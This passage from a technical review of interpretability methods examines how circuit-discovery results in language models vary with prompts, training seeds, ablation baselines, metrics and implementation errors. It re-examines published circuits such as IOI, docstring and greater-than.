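| 45 | 22.7 | 33.0 | 33.7 |

Of the 12 layers tested, the same ones had a significant effect in all three pairings, and the effect began around layer 36 each time. The layer with the largest effect varied. It was layer 45 in the second pairing and layer 39 in the third, so a researcher who tested only one pairing would have named a peak layer that did not hold across all three.

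Mazaheri also checked whether selection had inflated the effect at layer 39 (the winner's curse). The effect was 40.0 points on the 25 examples used to choose layers and heads and 36.4 points on 55 others, so the inflation was very small.

### Different connections, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* presents evidence that different circuits can carry out the same computation, mainly from a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, then has to produce the target. Some datasets used only rare words and others only common ones. The search used ACDC, which goes through the model's connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output.

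The searches covered five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and five kinds of dataset: four bands of word frequency and a mixture. Three independent searches for each combination gave 75 circuits. Pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. Pairs from different bands overlapped slightly less, by 0.013 to 0.032. These differences were statistically significant in all five models, so anyone comparing only which components the circuits contain might conclude that the models process rare words with a separate mechanism.

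Further tests gave little support to that conclusion:

- Adding the connections found for only one band to those found for every dataset raised accuracy on that band by 76 percentage points in the largest model, and by 73 points on the other datasets. Across the five models, the other datasets received 81% to 97% of the benefit. The same number of random connections added one to three points.
- Circuits did about as well on the data from another search in the same band as on their own. This was true even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches.
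- In the four larger models, copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another made the model produce the donor's target at least 94% of the time.

The heads known to do the copying were also much more stable than the connections. The connections found for every dataset included 85% to 100% of the previous-token and induction heads. The connections specific to one band more often involved heads that attend mainly to the first token or spread their attention widely.

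The circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, four of the five models showed the opposite asymmetry, which suggests the gap is not a general effect of word frequency.

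The transfer test gave a negative result, although it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit's own band, depending on the model. However, the band-specific connections did help their own band more, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and this was significant in every model. The advantage disappeared when ablation set the other connections to zero, but the three largest models then performed close to chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. The experiment therefore rules out a large degree of specialisation but not a small one.

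The paper also includes a positive control, a case in which two mechanisms were known to exist. Ten small transformers were trained on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt's contents and use a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks after the first layer damaged only the use of the memorised table.

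The same search and transfer tests detected the difference in all six models:

| Measure | Two circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy when transferred | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Circuits of these sizes would have an index of 0.14 by chance, and guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50% accuracy. The tests can therefore distinguish mechanisms that are this cleanly separated. They might miss a subtler division in a model trained on ordinary text.

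Finding a second circuit that works equally well contradicts the earlier claim only if the claim was that the model needs exactly the first circuit's connections. Evidence against a claim that rare words have their own mechanism comes from running the circuits on one another's prompts, not from comparing their lists of connections.

By this standard, the low overlaps that Méloux and colleagues found in the Llama models undermine claims about exact connections but do not show that the circuits work differently. The share of prompts on which a circuit disagreed with the full model varied relatively little between bootstrap runs, with a standard deviation of about 12% of its mean. Low overlap also occurs with methods other than EAP-IG. ACDC's circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped about as little, yet they scored 88% on the copying task, compared with 2% for EAP-IG circuits of the same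 size.

Claims about components can also hold when claims about connections fail. In the largest Pythia model, the connections found for every dataset gave only 12% accuracy by themselves. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 85 points, so the list of components was nearly complete even though the list of connections was not.

### Prompt families

A model sometimes uses different circuits when a prompt is reworded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call this rephrasing variance and distinguish it from resampling variance, which comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts drawn from several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at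 all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for the same task in Pythia-160M, and for IOI and greater-than in both models.

Wu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the average index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. This is probably because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets before selecting a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging over a mixture of templates can produce a similar circuit each time even if no single prompt uses all of it.

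Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found similar groups of prompts, or prompt families, with a different method. For each head that contributes to the answer, they identified the earlier components whose output causes it to attend where it does, then repeated this for those components until they reached the input. The method requires only one run on one prompt, with no corrupted version. On IOI, the circuits in GPT-2 small depended strongly on the order of the two names, while those in Pythia-160M depended on smaller changes in wording.

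A special role for name order fits Chen and colleagues' finding that their search without three key connections succeeded only when they treated the two orders as separate tasks. Franco and colleagues also found that heads received different signals in different families, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed language-specific signals between them. The same heads can therefore take part in a different computation, and a change in the list of connections doesn't necessarily mean that the computation has changed.

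Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited. The copying experiments show that low overlap alone cannot establish this. But Wu and colleagues do describe one case in which the difference affected the model's output. When they took a circuit that should encourage plural verbs from one sentence and patched it into another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to test a circuit on new templates before using it to control a model.

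They also tested whether sparse models, in which most weights are zero, use one circuit for all templates. In models that Gao and colleagues had trained, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a similar amount, so the sparser models may be reusing their few remaining parts for every task.

### Reducing the variation

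Some resampling variance comes from the way EAP-IG scores connections, and Wu and colleagues propose a replacement called CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted to the clean version in K steps. If a(k) is a connection's activation after k steps and g(k) is the gradient of the metric at that point, the scores are

EAP-IG = [a(K) − a(0)] × the average of g(0), …, g(K − 1)

CEAP = the sum of g(k) × [a(k + 1) − a(k)] for k = 0, …, K − 1.

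EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moves in that step. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 8 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and from 8 to 10 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The metric rises by 8. CEAP gives 8 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 8, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. A second connection with a steady gradient and a true effect of 6 would score 6 under both methods, so EAP-IG would wrongly rank it above the first.

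Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scores, calculated with infinitely small steps, always rank connections correctly if the connections' contributions to the metric simply add up. EAP-IG's scores can rank them incorrectly even in that case. Later layers of a transformer combine contributions in more complicated ways, so the proof does not guarantee a correct ranking there. Wu and colleagues also ran both methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using four samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and reproduced the full model about equally well. They compared the methods separately for each template, so the results show an improvement only in resampling variance.

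They identify a third kind of variation, sample-wise variance, in which a circuit that is faithful on average scores terribly on certain prompts. Their measure is

unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full model's output)|,

where both changes are from the corrupted to the clean prompt. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two differ by only 0.20. On one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's output hardly changed, so they reveal more about the division than about the circuit.

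A more direct way to obtain a stable circuit is to discard the parts that vary. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any search method whose result does not depend on the order of the prompts:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component or connection appears in the circuit.
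3. Include those that appear in more than a share τ of all possible runs, with 99.9% confidence, and leave out the rest.

A connection whose share of the runs is above τ is guaranteed to keep a majority after up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. Here r is log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down. The edits can affect a run only if at least one edited prompt is not deleted, which has a probability of 1 − p^r, so they can lower the connection's share by at most that amount. The connection therefore keeps its majority as long as 1 − p^r is no greater than τ − 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. Keeping a majority is a weaker condition than passing the threshold τ again.

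With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the default for Anani and colleagues' experiments on image models, r is 1. Raising p to 0.9 gives r = 5. The largest r they report, 59, requires deleting almost 99% of the prompts in each run, so it is practical only with large datasets. For comparison, a bootstrap dataset drawn from 100 prompts leaves out about 37 of them, which counts as about 37 edits. The guarantee also does not cover different search settings or a new template that changes every prompt. A connection that passes may still have substitutes that work equally well.

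In GPT-2 small, the procedure made EAP-IG's circuits smaller while their accuracy stayed at 100%. The IOI circuit shrank from 30% of the model's connections to 12.9%, and the greater-than circuit from 4% to 1%. Anani and colleagues chose the best p and τ for each task, which favours their method. Their IOI circuit also still has about 4,200 connections, compared with 20 in the circuit that Méloux and colleagues found for the same task and model.

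### New training runs

Retraining a model from a new random starting point changes more than any new set of prompts does. The heads in a layer have no fixed roles before training, so head 9.2 in one run may do what head 9.6 does in another. Researchers who compare runs therefore have to match heads by behaviour rather than by number.

The positive control in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ten transformers with the same design and task, differing only in their random seeds. Three failed to learn both rules to the required accuracy of 99%. Of the other seven, six passed a test for a clean division of the work between attention heads and MLP blocks, and one did not. Runs that reached the required accuracy therefore did not always divide the work in the same way, even between whole classes of component.

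Components can also change roles within a single training run. The paper cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed the IOI and successor circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training and found that the algorithms remained stable while the components carrying them out changed. By contrast, the short fine-tuning runs that Gupta and Gupta studied left nearly all of the most important heads in place.

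## Changing the ablation, the metric or the implementation

Two researchers can test every head of the same model on the same prompts and still disagree about which heads matter. They may replace a head's output with different values or measure the damage differently, and sometimes the code removes something other than the head.

### What each ablation removes

Part of a head's output is usually the same on every prompt. Only the rest carries information about the prompt, but later layers may depend on the constant part too.

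Suppose a head outputs a single number, 11 when the right name is Mary and 9 when it is John, so most of its output is constant. Each name is right on half of the prompts. Later layers set Mary's logit minus John's to 3 × (output − 10), so the intact model always favours the right name by 3. The table shows four ways to ablate this head and, for each, the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' probabilities.

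| Ablation | Replacement value | Result | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | John is ahead by 30 on every prompt | 14.8 |
| Mean | The head's average output, 10 | The names tie | 0.5 |
| Resample | Its output on a random prompt, 11 or 9 | The right name is ahead by 3 on half of the prompts and behind by 3 on the rest | 1.4 |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the predictions least, 10 | The names tie | 0.5 |

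The average logit difference drops from 3 to 0 in all four cases, but measured by KL divergence, the head looks 30 times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the head's output, and an output of 0 acts on the later layers as overwhelming evidence for John. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, the dose is −10 on half of the prompts and +10 on the rest. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

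The four ablations therefore measure different things. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on anything the head supplies, including a constant. Mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the head's output varies between prompts. Resample ablation removes the right information and often supplies wrong information in its place. Optimal ablation measures how well the model can perform when the head provides no information about the prompt.

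The optimal constant equals the mean here only because the example is symmetrical. If Mary were right on three-quarters of the prompts, the mean would be 10.5 and the optimal constant about 10.3, because probabilities do not rise in proportion to logits. The mean can also be a value that the head never produces. If a head outputs 0 and 20 equally often, its mean is 10, but later layers have never received a 10 and may respond to it erratically.

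### The case for optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation and compared it with the other methods on the IOI task. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The comparison included counterfactual ablation, which is activation patching from a sentence with different names. They consider it the best earlier method when a suitable partner sentence exists, so they used it as a reference for the rankings.

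| Ablation | Average effect | Effect relative to optimal ablation, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 1 | 0.907 |

The ablation methods differ in how they order the components as well as in the effect sizes they give, and zero ablation is the furthest from the reference. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same effect for the median component, but their average effects differ by a factor of eight, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

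Li and Janson argue that an ablation can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model respond as if to a different prompt or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributes, so they look for the replacement that does the least damage. Let g(a) be the average KL divergence when the constant a replaces the output on every prompt, and let a* be the constant that minimises g. If a replacement A is random but independent of the prompt, then

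average effect of A = average of g(A) ≥ g(a*).

Zero, mean and resample ablation all use replacements of this kind, so none can have a smaller effect than optimal ablation. Any effect beyond that of optimal ablation must be spoofing, because a* also contains no information about the prompt. By this measure, spoofing accounts for about 89% of zero ablation's effect on the median component and 67% of mean ablation's.

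The proof shows that optimal ablation gives the smallest effect, but the smallest effect is not the right measure of importance for every question. A researcher who wants to know whether a head can be deleted from the model needs the result of zero ablation. Li and Janson acknowledge that the fitted constant may activate a route that the intact model does not use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers give reason to doubt this, since they are spare mechanisms for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Even the best constant may pass false information to later layers if every possible output of a head has a specific meaning there.

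In practice, the constants come from gradient descent, so they are only approximately optimal and take much more computation than an average. Averaging can also fail to ablate anything. The IOI sentences differ in length, so at the last positions of the longest sentence, the average over prompts is that sentence's own activation, and replacing a head's output with it changes nothing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt as a remedy. The choice of ablation also affects how faithful a published circuit appears.

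### Where the baseline makes little difference

Zero and mean ablation should agree when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides evidence for this from seven models. The experiment ablated the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule and measured how much worse each model became at preferring grammatical sentences. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, average activations were near zero and the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations were often far from zero. Researchers have also tested more circuits in GPT-2 than in any other model, so zero-ablation results there especially need a second baseline.

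*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Setting these heads to zero lowered the score by 40.6%, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3%, compared with 6.0% for setting five random heads to zero. The loss on general tasks was only 1.0% with either method, so the claim that the five heads are specific to mathematics held under both.

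Mean ablation can make a selected group of components look less different from other components. In the grammar experiment, it lowered performance by 7.9% when applied to the selected units and by 5.8% when applied to random ones. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that the practical versions of mean ablation often separated groups of heads only weakly in reasoning models. The paper therefore uses zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads' complete output.

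The baseline can also affect tests that keep a group of heads and ablate the rest. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeated such tests with zeros in place of means. The selected heads still mattered when only they were removed. But in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison group labelled "near-zero" retained 69.9% of the full model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero, although removing that group reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. A group can thus appear nearly sufficient even though removing it has little effect. The paper suggests that other heads perform the same function, or that setting them to zero removes interference.

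### A Gemma feature that lost its head

In 2026, a hobbyist described a case in which the baseline determined whether there was an effect. The hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that respond when a token repeats, as in A B … A. The highest-scoring feature responded to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. The hobbyist then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time over 2,000 repeated-token sequences and measured the change in the feature's activation.

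| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The first column suggests a simple circuit in which head 3 drives the feature, and the hobbyist had half-drafted a report of it before trying mean ablation. With mean ablation, head 3's effect has the opposite sign and no head stands out. This rules out the claim that head 3's response to the prompt drives the feature, but not the claim that the feature depends on head 3 producing some output.

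The results do not support even the weaker claim that no head drives the feature. The search covered eight heads, but the residual stream after layer 12 also contains the output of 96 heads in earlier layers. The averages came from the same repeated-token sequences as the test, so they may preserve part of a signal that head 3 sends whenever a token repeats. An average over ordinary text would remove more of that signal. The hobbyist did not ablate several heads together to check for backups, or run resample ablation, which would show whether the feature follows head 3's output on other prompts.

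In the same experiment, ablating head 6 lowered a different feature, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30% with either baseline. Head 6 also had a larger effect on the model's copying accuracy than any other head in the layer.

### Code that removes something else

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an error in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and a matrix converts these into a contribution to all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. If z(h) is the output of head h and W(h) is its part of the matrix, the layer adds

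W(1)z(1) + W(2)z(2) + … + W(12)z(12).

Ablating head h means setting z(h) to zero before the multiplication. The program instead calculated the whole sum and set 64 of its 768 coordinates to zero. This removes a twelfth of the coordinates of every head's contribution, so eleven-twelfths of the intended head's coordinates remain. The mistake is easy to make because programmers change activations with "hooks", pieces of code attached to a part of the model, and the most obvious place to attach one is the output of the whole attention layer.

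Huang compared the two versions on a copying task with prompts such as "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3", where each w is a common word and the answer is w4. The effects of the 144 heads under the wrong version had a correlation of only 0.057 with those under the correct version, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Two random lists of five would share 0.17 heads on average, so the wrong version was no better than chance at finding the important heads. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists also shared no heads.

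A direct test of the intervention can expose the error. Huang's code checks that the correct hook sets exactly the chosen head's 64 numbers to zero, leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged, and has no effect once removed. Running more prompts would not have exposed the error, since the wrong intervention can also give repeatable results.

Similar mistakes can arise when a researcher identifies something in one set of activations and intervenes on another. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes an example in Mamba, a type of language model that does not use attention. Each Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream it received, so a researcher who saves only the stream gets the version from one block earlier. Jiang found that the two versions differed by 31% of the stream's size in the middle of the model and by more than 90% at either end. For Pythia, a common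 software setting returns the last layer's activations after an extra normalisation step, so a probe trained on them does not match an ablation of the layer's raw output.

### Metrics with no room to move

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and it changes only when the model's top answer changes. Huang illustrates both limitations with the copying task and a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, has no lower bound and changes whenever that probability changes.

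| Task | Accuracy | Average log-probability | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99.5% | −0.83 | 44% |
| Addition | 0.0% | −7.44 | 0.06% |

No ablation can lower the model's accuracy at addition, so a sweep scored by accuracy would find no head that helps with it. In the copying task, an ablation can substantially lower the probability of the right word but leave it as the top answer, so accuracy doesn't change. In Xu's results for OLMoE, accuracy also stayed the same when ablating a group of heads cut the logit difference by three-quarters.

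Huang therefore ranked the heads by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability. The ranking from 100 copying prompts had a rank correlation of 0.974 with the ranking from 100 others. The top five heads on the first set were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability on the second set by an average of 0.412, which corresponds to a drop in probability of about a third. The average drop in log-probability was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws in either comparison had as large an average effect as the top five (p = 0.001).

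It is less clear that these heads are specific to copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying, which gave an average of 0.139 for the top five and 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang then reran the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The top five heads' effects on copying were still larger than those of either set of random heads, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The evidence for specificity was only suggestive at first, and the larger run weakened it. In DistilGPT2, the top five heads did pass the test of specificity (p = 0.001).

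None of GPT-2 small's four induction heads from the IOI circuit is in Huang's top five, although the task is a standard example of what induction heads do. One possible explanation is that induction heads compensate for one another when only one is missing. Another is that zero ablation exaggerates the importance of heads in the first layers, since every later layer receives their constant output. Huang did not run mean ablation, so the second explanation is untested. Addition is also a weak control because the model cannot do it. A task that GPT-2 does well without copying would better show whether the five heads matter in general.

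### Removing one direction or many

Probes raise the same problem. After training a probe to read a property from a layer, researchers often remove the direction the probe uses and check whether the model's performance falls. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation, the new activation is h − (h · w)w. Jiang shows that this usually leaves the property in place. Suppose the layer stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's performance depends on which copy it was using, so researchers can't tell from the size of the drop whether the model needs y.

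Jiang trained small networks of five types on three tasks: parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd), tracking the combined effect of a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. In the cells Jiang checked, a new probe trained after the ablation recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until the new probe did no better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions were gone.

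This reversed the results for parity and permutations. The models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed, which suggested that they did not use the information. When the whole set was removed, they lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 4% for random sets of directions of the same size. The exception was Mamba on parity, which lost 46% on average and varied widely between training runs. In one of those runs, no linear probe could read the property after the removal, but the model still solved the task.

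The location found also depends on the measurement. When Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to count brackets, probes were most accurate at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. In a 24-layer Mamba model, the corresponding layers were 23 and 19. Because removing a single direction does not remove the property, the second measurement shows where the model is sensitive to that direction, not where it depends on the information.

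### Two tests for a redundant layer

Researchers who want to shrink a model look for layers that duplicate one another. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests for this. The replacement test overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of another's, and the interchange test swaps the positions of the two layers. Both measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's.

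The interchange and replacement tests can disagree completely. Suppose one layer adds 1 to a number in the residual stream and another adds 5. Interchanging the layers leaves the total at 6, but replacing one with a copy of the other changes it to 2 or 10. Interchange therefore tests whether the order of the two layers matters, and replacement tests whether one can substitute for the other. Neither directly measures the effect of removing a layer.

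Garcia used each test to choose which layers to remove and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The last column shows the result for a single random choice of layers.

| Model, layers removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one | 17: +2.5% | 32: +11.2% | 10: +6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, three | 15, 17, 20: +10.2% | 28, 31, 32: +48.1% | 10, 20, 25: +17.2% |
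| Llama-3.1-8B, one | 25: +9.2% | 11: +9.2% | 3: +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 24, 25, 26: +40.3% | 9, 10, 11: +39.1% | 14, 19, 22: +40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, the layers chosen with the replacement test were worse than those from the random draw. The layers chosen with the interchange test were much better, although how much better depends on how Garcia used the scores to select a set of layers. Three layers spread further apart, also chosen with the interchange test, raised perplexity by 15.3%.

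In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests chose entirely different layers, but removing either set raised perplexity by the same amount. A researcher who used only one test would place the redundancy around layer 10 or around layer 25, with equally good evidence. When three layers were removed, both tests did only slightly better than the random draw. A method that directly measured the effect of removals on perplexity chose layers 10, 11 and 25, from both regions, and removing them raised perplexity by only 28.3%. Layers that each seem redundant next to their neighbours are therefore not necessarily the best ones to remove together.

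### Lists decided by ties

When several components have the same score, the software still has to put one first. In Jiang's bracket task, probes were perfectly accurate at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best layer" was whichever one the program picked. In a four-layer Mamba network, it picked layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Removing the probe's direction at the picked layer eliminated 12% to 14% of the accuracy above chance in some runs and none in the others. Averaging these figures makes the training runs look inconsistent, although the difference comes from the choice of layer. Jiang's remedy is to take the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

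Ties had a larger effect on a claim about heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 heads to produce the next step of short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero, then compared the circuits in two ways. One comparison grouped connections by layer and component type. The other ranked heads by the number of selected connections passing through them.

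The July 2026 abstract reported that exact connections overlapped little but that the selected heads stayed stable. The revised paper withdraws the second conclusion. On problems that both models solved, the top ten heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight of the ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. Breaking ties at random lowered the index to 0.028, with the same circuits and scores. The groups of connections had an index of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random draws weighted by their scores.

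Head numbers have no fixed meaning across training runs. This was another reason to doubt the original result, in which pairs of 90%-sparse models trained from different random seeds had an index of about 0.95. It is also why the corrected figure does not show that the ordinary and sparse models solve the problems differently.

Sheng and Fu also tested all 1,024 heads individually, with both mean ablation and activation patching. The index between the two models' top tens was 0.006, about what chance would give. Connection counts had shortlisted ten heads for each of nine tasks in each model. Of these 90 selections per model, 31 in the ordinary model and 46 in the sparse one were among the 100 heads with the largest effects under mean ablation, compared with about nine expected by chance. The counts were therefore informative but missed many of the strongest heads.

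Some conclusions about the circuits did hold when the extraction method changed. Sheng and Fu compared models trained on single-rule proofs, multi-rule proofs or both before reinforcement learning. For two kinds of circuit, they ran the extraction with each head's query and key merged and again with them separate, and the three groups ranked the same by circuit size. The ranking did change with the amount of prediction error allowed during pruning. With a limit of 0.04, the models trained on both kinds of proof had the largest circuits, but with limits of 0.08 to 0.20, those trained only on single-rule proofs did.

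## Re-tests of published task circuits

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from one way of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried other ways on this circuit and two more.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make six choices:

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
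|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons | Heads |
| What to cut | A part's whole output, one connection, or one path from input to output | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, the mean, or the value from another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies | Specific positions |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt a clean run |
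| Target | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then re-tested the IOI circuit with other combinations:

- Cutting connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. With specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
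- Using values from another prompt instead of means lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs.
- Scores were also lower when they did not distinguish between token positions.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left all the connections among the circuit's 26 heads in place, including those they had not described as part of the circuit. The connections they described are therefore less faithful than the circuit they tested.

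A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and when more sentences went into the mean.

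The scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model hardly preferred either name on those prompts. An average score near 87% therefore does not describe the typical prompt.

The re-test by Miller and colleagues undermined the IOI circuit's faithfulness score. They did not search for a new circuit, so the list of 26 heads is unchanged, but they argue that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different list.

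Whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend on the ablation method. An example comes from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the true circuit. One program calculates the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. A connection in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which erases this information, but can be left out under resample ablation, which replaces it with identical information.

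Conmy and colleagues (2023) had used two such models to judge three search methods based on resample ablation, but their reference circuits were the ones for zero ablation, which differ from those for resample ablation. None of the methods fully recovered them. When Miller and colleagues switched to the reference circuits for resample ablation and adapted two of the methods to cut connections, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

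The second published circuit is for docstrings, notes inside a program that describe a function's inputs. A four-layer model without MLP blocks has to name the next input in the order the function lists them. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) reported that their circuit was right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead of whole heads, the score fell if they replaced the cut connections' values with values from another prompt, and rose if they used mean values. The score also fell sharply when they kept the heads only at the token positions in the published circuit. The heads must therefore be important at other positions too, which contradicts the published account of where the computation happens.

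The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with values from another prompt. That prompt was always about an athlete in a different sport, so the ablation pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This result does not refute the work of Nanda and colleagues, who found the circuit in 2023, because they were trying to locate where the recall happens, not to reproduce the whole behaviour.

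### Prompts on which circuit and model disagree

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the prompts on which circuits fail worst. It ran three circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence from the full model. The first test paired any clean prompt with any corrupted one, and the second matched the pairs as in the original experiments. For IOI, matched prompts have the same place and object and differ only in the names. The "worst 0.1%" value is the divergence that only one pair in 1,000 exceeds.

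| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: worst 0.1% | Matched: mean | Matched: worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 10.81 | 0.59 | 3.85 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 9.46 | 1.38 | 6.06 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.63 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

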